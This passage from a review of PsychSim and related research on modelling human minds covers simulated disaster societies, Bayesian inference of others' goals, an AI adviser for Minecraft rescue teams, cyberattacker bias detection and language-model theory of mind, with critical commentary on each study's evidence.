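| Chicago | 3 | 30% | 7% | 13% | 44% | 83% |
| Johns Hopkins | 1 | 46% | 6% | 16% | 25% | 77% |
| Johns Hopkins | 2 | 45% | 24% | 23% | 13% | 40% |
| Johns Hopkins | 3 | 30% | 16% | 18% | 31% | 66% |

Neither team ever found as many as a quarter of the causal links, and at least three-quarters of the links they proposed were wrong.

Too little data was part of the problem. In the first challenge, the builders limited how many residents the teams could sample, as a real survey would. *DARPA Ground Truth Program Overview* (Naugle, 2020) reports that the limits caused a lot of frustration and that accuracy was lower than the organisers had hoped. A third team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, later analysed the first challenge using the data that each of the other teams had collected, and then using everything the simulation had produced.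 It found 14 and 16 per cent of Disaster World's links with the two smaller datasets, and still only 26 per cent with the full data.

Language was another obstacle, because the researchers had to guess what the builders' variable names meant, and their everyday knowledge could mislead them. For example, a variable called "has Child" in the program's simulated city suggested families, but it only raised a resident's expenses. The builders also had to decide which of their variables the researchers' terms referred to. Graziul and colleagues point out that two teams could use the same words for different processes, or describe the same process in different words. Some of the marks for explanation may therefore be too low or too high.

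The prescriptions did much better than the explanations. In the third challenge, the Chicago team found only 7 per cent of the links, but 83 per cent of its prescriptions fell within the acceptable range. Graziul and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happened because the explain test gave every link the same credit, however little it mattered, whereas choosing a good policy may require knowing only the few strongest causes. They add that the research teams beat chance on most tasks across the program. But the published scores don't show how well guessing would have done in Disaster World, and some prescribe questions in the program gave credit for moving a result in the right direction, which a guess will often do.

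None of these scores measures how well PsychSim predicts real evacuations. The program called for plausible societies and discouraged the builders from describing them as copies of real ones. It also left open whether a research method that succeeds in a simulation would succeed with real people. The difficulty of working out Disaster World's rules doesn't make them lifelike either, since arbitrary rules could be just as hard to discover.

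### Residents driven by language models

Newer evacuation simulations replace the goal weights and links with a large language model. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues, 2026) simulates residents of a small grid-shaped town who face a spreading fire, smoke that shortens their view, and traffic. Each resident has a written persona with details such as age, job, friends, trust in alerts and attitude to risk. When an alarm sounds or smoke comes close, the language model chooses a goal, such as evacuating or going home for a pet. It also chooses the route, and an ordinary path-finding program works out the next few steps.

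This lets a simulation follow a resident through several decisions, whereas the anthrax study modelled only one. A resident can ignore a text message, notice smoke later, set off and then turn back because of traffic. The language model can also take account of a pet or a frightened neighbour without an expert having to specify a numerical link for each. Mendoza and colleagues object that many evacuation models assume rational people who all behave alike. The anthrax agents don't all behave alike, because they differ in their beliefs, priorities and views of cause and effect, but they are still rational in the sense that each favours the option it expects to serve its goals best.

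The two approaches also let a user inspect different things. With the anthrax agents, a user can change the effect of antibiotics on risk, run the survey again and trace any changed prediction back to that number. The fire simulation keeps a readable log. One entry records that a resident, Isabella, has noticed heavy traffic, rates the urgency at 0.20, and decides to evacuate and contact another resident, Klaus. A user can edit Isabella's persona and see what she does differently, but the language model weighs traffic against danger internally, and the reasons in the log may not be the ones that determined her choice.

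Both approaches use human data to build the agents, so it matters what data remains to test them. Pynadath and colleagues compared each agent's answer with that of the person it represented. This is a demanding test, though their models did little better than a fixed guess. Mendoza and colleagues gave the language model data from a virtual-reality experiment that had recorded which routes people chose and how long they took to decide. They also describe how Chen and colleagues had earlier used survey data to bring a language model's predictions closer to theories of behaviour, but only for the choice of whether to evacuate.

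In one of Mendoza and colleagues' tests, a cautious resident and a risk-prone one walk home past a fire that does not spread. The cautious resident stays as far from the fire as the map allows, and the risk-prone one passes closer. This confirms that the agents act on their assigned personas, but showing that their behaviour is realistic would require comparing it with that of real cautious and risk-prone people.

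## Agents that infer what human teammates believe and want

In a disaster simulation, the modeller supplies each resident's beliefs and goals, and the program works out what the resident will do. Software that assists real people has to do the reverse and infer what they believe and want from what they do. In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) objected that PsychSim, as Pynadath and Marsella presented it in 2005, could only simulate behaviour from given mental states, and that nobody had used it to infer those states.

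That description fits the 2005 paper but not the work that followed. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Posterior Probabilities of Mental Models*, Ito, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) worked out how a bully could learn what kind of teacher he faces by watching her. Later projects used PsychSim to make similar inferences about rescue teams and hackers.

### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

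The bully starts with several mental models of the teacher and a probability for each. When she acts, he multiplies each model's probability by how likely that model made the action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(model | action) = P(action | model) × P(model) / (the sum of the same product over all the models)

P(action | model) is difficult to find. An agent that solves a POMDP always takes its best action, so each mental model gives one action a probability of 1 and every other action 0. Suppose a strict teacher's best option is to punish the bully and a lax teacher's is to do nothing. After one punishment, the bully is certain that his teacher is strict. If she then ignores his next attack, neither model fits both actions, and the formula divides zero by zero.

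Ito and colleagues therefore turned the value of each action into a probability. Their slides, *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities of Mental Models*, give these values for two of the teachers:

| Teacher's action | Value to a strict teacher | Value to a lax teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the bully | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Punish the onlooker | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Punish the class | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

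One method calculates an action's probability by dividing its value by the total value of all the actions open to that teacher. The strict teacher then punishes the bully with probability 0.75 / 2.15 = 0.349, and the lax one with probability 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. If the bully begins undecided, one punishment raises his probability that she is strict to 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.25), or 58 per cent. Five punishments in a row raise it to 84 per cent.

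Another method ranks the actions from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) and makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its rank. The bully's confidence then reaches 73 per cent after one punishment and 99 per cent after five.

Ito and colleagues found problems with both methods. In one of their examples, doing nothing is the best option for the lax teacher and the second best for the strict teacher, but the division method gives it a probability of one third in both cases, so seeing her do nothing doesn't help the bully work out which type she is. The ranking method ignores how close the values are. If four actions are worth 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.89, it still gives the best one a probability of 64 per cent.

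PsychSim's mental models now usually use a softmax rule, which handles both cases better. With the multiplier of 10 from the anthrax study, the rule gives doing nothing a probability of 70 per cent for the lax teacher and 26 per cent for the strict one. It gives the best of the four nearly equal actions only 29 per cent.

Changing the rule does not fix a bad list of candidate models. As Gurney and colleagues noted in their 2021 survey, a PsychSim agent will interpret even random behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, because every model on its list includes one. Short lists are convenient, and *Minimal Mental Models* suggested that a few models can be enough, but the list must include the right one.

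### Recovering a teammate's goal weights

Wu and colleagues estimated the goal weights instead of picking them from a list. Thespian's fitting does something similar for a scripted character, but it holds the other characters' goals fixed. Wu and colleagues wanted a method for teammates who must learn each other's goals as they work.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents, a medic and an explorer, who search a grid for victims. The medic prepares each victim for evacuation, and then both agents must be in the same place and evacuate the victim at the same time. The medic can call the explorer over. The researchers set the agents' true weights, recorded 16 runs of 25 steps, and checked whether the method could recover the weights from the recordings.

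1. The method starts with a few candidate goal profiles for each agent, such as one that values only its own tasks and one that values only helping. It updates their probabilities after every recorded action, which reconstructs what each agent could have inferred about the other by that point.
2. It gives the medic equal goal weights and simulates what a medic with those weights would do. The simulated explorer behaves according to the probabilities from step 1.
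3. It compares the simulation with the recordings. If the simulated medic evacuates too few victims, for example, the weight on evacuating goes up. The size of each correction is proportional to the gap.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 30 times, and does the same for the explorer.

The table shows the medic's results when the explorer's true goals were not among the candidates. The counts are averages per run.

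| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight | Count with true weights | Count with recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest victim | 0.06 | 0.00 | 11.86 | 14.48 |
| Searching | 0.06 | 0.16 | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| Preparing victims | 0.19 | 0.29 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.94 | 2.66 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.26 | 8.97 | 7.78 |
| Calling for help | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.78 | 4.44 |

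The recovered weights reproduce the medic's behaviour well but misrepresent what the medic wants. The medic's true weight on evacuating is 21 times its weight on waiting, but the two recovered weights are almost equal. A medic who waits because the explorer is late behaves much like one who enjoys waiting. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that different weights can produce the same behaviour. The error hardly matters for predicting the next move in the same task, but it would matter to an assistant that tried to explain a teammate's motives or predict what the medic would do in a task where nobody has to wait.

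The choice of candidates also mattered. When Wu and colleagues ran the method on the assumption that each teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the weights never settled. The method did reproduce the behaviour of agents who began the task unsure of each other's goals. Wu and colleagues left tests on recordings of people for future work.

### Advising rescue teams in Minecraft

Researchers used PsychSim with human teams in DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) program. Three players, each at their own computer, searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. A medic identified injuries, an engineer cleared rubble and a transporter moved victims quickly. They talked over a voice channel, and an adviser, either a person or a program, could send them text messages.

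Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2022) describe ATOMIC, an adviser they built in PsychSim, in *Inferring Player and Team Models in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Task*. They wanted ATOMIC's reasoning about teamwork to carry over to other tasks, so they gave it almost no information about the game. It relied instead on measurements from other research groups' programs, such as how evenly the players shared the conversation.

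ATOMIC used these to infer five hidden qualities of the team: how well the players managed their emotions, coordinated, motivated each other, kept track of resources and helped one another. Its starting beliefs came from a survey. For instance, anxious players lowered its estimate of how well the team would manage emotions, and experienced gamers raised its estimate for tracking resources. During the mission, it treated evenly shared conversation as evidence of coordination and idleness as evidence of poor tracking. Pynadath and colleagues chose these links by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork".

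ATOMIC had seven possible messages, each with a condition that had to hold before it could send it.

| Message | Condition | Intended to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder of a time a player was stuck | Between missions, after a wait of over 15 seconds | Coordination |
| Congratulations | A player brings a victim in for treatment | Motivation, emotions |
| Report that a player is ignoring requests | A teammate's requests have gone unanswered | Helping one another |
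| "It is still early, so explore" | 5 minutes in | Tracking resources |
| "It is getting late, so explore less" | 10 minutes in | Tracking resources |
| Suggestion to help a player | That player has five open requests | Coordination |
| Question about possible problems | The team has been idle for a while | Coordination, helping one another |

When a condition held, ATOMIC compared the expected reward of sending the message with that of staying silent. Its reward function gave the five qualities equal weight and subtracted a penalty for the attention each message required. It could send each message only once per mission.

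The 2022 paper only proposed an evaluation. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions through Decision-Theoretic Reasoning* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reported the results for thirteen teams. Teams advised by ATOMIC had the lowest mission scores of any group and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started. They had also tended to score lower on game skills beforehand, so the advice may not have caused these results. Even teams with human advisers did not do significantly better than teams with no adviser. ATOMIC's teams did have the best score of any group for collective effort.

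Pynadath and colleagues also compared behaviour before and after individual messages. In every mission, the players completed activities at a higher rate after being congratulated. Unanswered requests became less common after 12 of 18 reports that someone was ignoring them, but if rises and falls were equally likely, chance would produce a result at least that good about 12 per cent of the time. After the suggestion to help a player, the problem that the suggestion addressed became less common in only 2 of 20 missions. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a mission starts with no victims treated and no requests open, so the numbers of treated victims and open requests would tend to increase with time whatever ATOMIC sent.

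In *Improving Teamwork through a Decision-Theoretic Coach in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Game*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) report a closer look at the teams, which suggests that many messages had little effect. Most teams acknowledged only one or two of them aloud, and nobody acknowledged the congratulations. The players distrusted all the software advisers, though they distrusted ATOMIC the least. Pynadath and colleagues had suggested that ATOMIC could explain its advice by comparing the futures it predicted with and without each message. Researchers have also used PsychSim to study the calibration of people's trust in machines, according to Gurney and colleagues (2024).

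Some of ATOMIC's advice was wrong because its information misrepresented what players meant. Players could mark blocks in the building, and ATOMIC treated these markers as requests, though sometimes they were only reminders to the player who had placed them. In one mission, ATOMIC suggested helping a player called Red, but when a teammate asked, Red knew of no requests. In another team, the same message led that team's Red to describe where a victim was, and a teammate treated the victim. ATOMIC could not tell these cases apart because it represented the quality of the teamwork, not what Red knew or intended.

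Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, analysed messages from all six of the program's software advisers. Mission scores were higher when more of the messages shared information (r = 0.32) or reported progress (r = 0.25), and lower when more of them were motivational (r = −0.24). One team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. These are correlations, so struggling teams may have received more encouragement.

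*Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* reports that ASIST's software agents as a group beat human observers at inferring what training the participants had received and at predicting their rescues. Turning such inferences into useful advice seems to have been harder. Fouse, who took part in the program, said in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) that AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time was "a bit limited".

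Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, puts much of the blame on the task, which teams could do well without rich social interaction. This is plausible, since players who can talk can just ask each other. But the confusion over Red's markers shows that a better model of one player's mind would sometimes have improved the advice.

### Inferring the biases of hackers

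Some of the lab's recent work uses PsychSim to model cyberattackers. It is part of ReSCIND, a program at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks*, the program aims to exploit attackers' biases so that they waste time and effort and expose themselves sooner.

In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), a PsychSim defender watches an attacker and forms beliefs about five possible biases. One is confirmation bias, which here means sticking with a method despite evidence that it doesn't work. If an attacker keeps using a method that succeeds less often than he is assumed to have expected, his score for this bias rises. If the method succeeds at least as often as expected, the score falls slightly. The rule is easy to inspect, but it could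 also raise the score of an unbiased attacker who has run out of alternatives.

In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) added a sixth bias, ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. An attacker with this bias might exploit a well-documented weakness in a standard server rather than attack a custom-built program that could offer more. The data came from experiments in which participants spent two eight-hour sessions attacking a simulated company network. A large language model converted their notes and the network logs into sequences of actions for the defender to interpret.

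Carney and colleagues ran the new model and the existing loss-aversion model on 1,583 observations from 29 participants. The loss-aversion model gave a higher average probability (0.44 against 0.21) but never went above 0.5, while the new model went above it 15 per cent of the time. Carney and colleagues conclude that loss aversion currently explains the behaviour better. The comparison cannot show that, because it measures only how high the estimates are and a model that gave everyone a probability of 0.9 would have a higher average than either model but be useless for prediction.

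A better test would compare the model's estimates across the three experiments. Two of them planted misleading files and risky shortcuts to trigger particular biases, and the third did not, so a good model's estimates for the third should differ. Carney and colleagues do not report this comparison. They call their work preliminary and say the definitive test would be a defender that acts on its inferences and changes what the attacker does.

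### Deciding when to think about minds

In each of these projects, the designers decided in advance which mental states the agent would consider. Gurney and colleagues based a wider criticism on this in 2024. They distinguish prompted theory of mind, which needs a cue, from spontaneous theory of mind, such as wondering why a stranger in a queue is buying something extravagant. A shopping assistant with only the prompted ability might spoil a celebration by warning the shopper about the budget.

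Gurney and colleagues count PsychSim among the prompted systems because its designers set how many steps an agent looks ahead, which gives the agent a cue for how to reason about others. They compare this to telling people how many rounds of a game they will play, which changes how those people think about their opponents. ATOMIC's message conditions are an even clearer example of built-in cues.

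The evidence for the human standard in this argument is uncertain. Some experiments found that infants look longer at a scene when an actor holds a false belief, which suggests that they track beliefs without being asked. Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that this result has replicated poorly. In another experiment, adults respond faster when a figure on the screen shares their view of some dots, but an arrow in place of the figure has the same effect.

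There is also a sense in which PsychSim agents think about minds too readily. An agent that plans by lookahead simulates the others at every decision, whether or not their minds matter. What it lacks is a way to judge when the effort is worthwhile, and Gurney's 2026 paper proposes one. An agent should reason about another's mind when

λ₁ · IA + λ₂ · (1 − AT) + λ₃ · |RS − 1| > θ

IA measures how much the two sides' information differs, and AT measures how easily the agent can solve the problem without considering minds. RS is the agent's sophistication divided by the sophistication it attributes to the other. The λs are weights and θ is a threshold. In a further step, the agent decides whether to accept or discard the conclusion.

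Gurney describes a difference in information as a necessary condition, since without one there is nothing to infer, but the formula doesn't enforce this. Suppose all the weights and the threshold are 1. With no difference in information, an AT of 0.2 and an RS of 1.5, the total is 0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. This exceeds the threshold, so the agent starts reasoning about the other mind anyway. Gurney recognises the problem and leaves it to future simulations, which will also test whether the rule saves computation without losing accuracy.

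*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) addresses how to infer what someone believes from what they have seen and heard. In its example, Sam sees a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She should believe the label unless a friend she trusts has already told her that the bag contains popcorn. The method builds candidate accounts of what Sam saw and heard, in what order and from whom, and checks how well each explains her behaviour.

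They contrast this with PsychSim, which they say focuses on actions and utility and does not cover how beliefs form. That description is a little harsh, since the bully in the 2004 classroom simulation considered how much he trusted a speaker before believing a message. But ATOMIC had no such history for Red, and having one might have helped it tell a request from a private reminder.

The new method also measures confidence differently from Bayes' rule. If the candidates fit the behaviour with scores f₁, f₂, …, one formula for confidence is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…. Three candidates that each score 0.4 produce a confidence of 78 per cent, whereas Bayes' rule would give three equally good candidates with equal starting probabilities 33 per cent each. Gurney and Marsella point out that high confidence means that the behaviour makes sense, not that the best candidate is the only good explanation.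 A program that has to act on one explanation would still need to check how close the other candidates' scores are. A working program shows that the theory is consistent, but the theory has not yet been tested on people.

### Whether language models represent other minds

Large language models have no designer-written list of mental models, but Gurney argues that they still depend on cues, because leading models clearly reason about minds only when someone asks them to. The 2024 paper describes a language model that passed 75 per cent of 40 false-belief tests but failed after trivial changes to the wording.

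In *Mind or Message*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test. Agents from two families of language models held 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts. Each agent had a private table showing how much it valued each of five issues. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, and they only had to notice this to agree on it.

The agents reached a deal 96 per cent of the time, but they missed the best outcome on the shared issue in 77 per cent of deals. A deal picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would do about as well on that issue. When Li and colleagues asked for their partner's top priority, the agents answered correctly 51 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for random guessing. So they had learned something about their partners, but not enough to use it well. People often make the same mistake of assuming a conflict where there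 is none.

Li and colleagues then showed the same transcripts to models acting as outside readers, and changed only the reader's own table of values. Readers whose values matched the negotiator's identified the negotiator's top priority 67 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for readers with opposing values. Since the evidence was identical, the readers must have been projecting some of their own preferences onto the negotiator.

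Bayes' rule offers some protection against this because the observer's own goals do not appear in it. A PsychSim agent will misjudge a negotiator if its candidate models or starting probabilities are wrong, but not just because its own goals differ. However, someone has to write the candidate models for each new situation. *AutoToM* (2025) describes the same trade-off between language models, which make systematic errors, and handcrafted models, which are more robust but don't transfer to new domains. It proposes automating both the construction of the agent models and the Bayesian inference over them.
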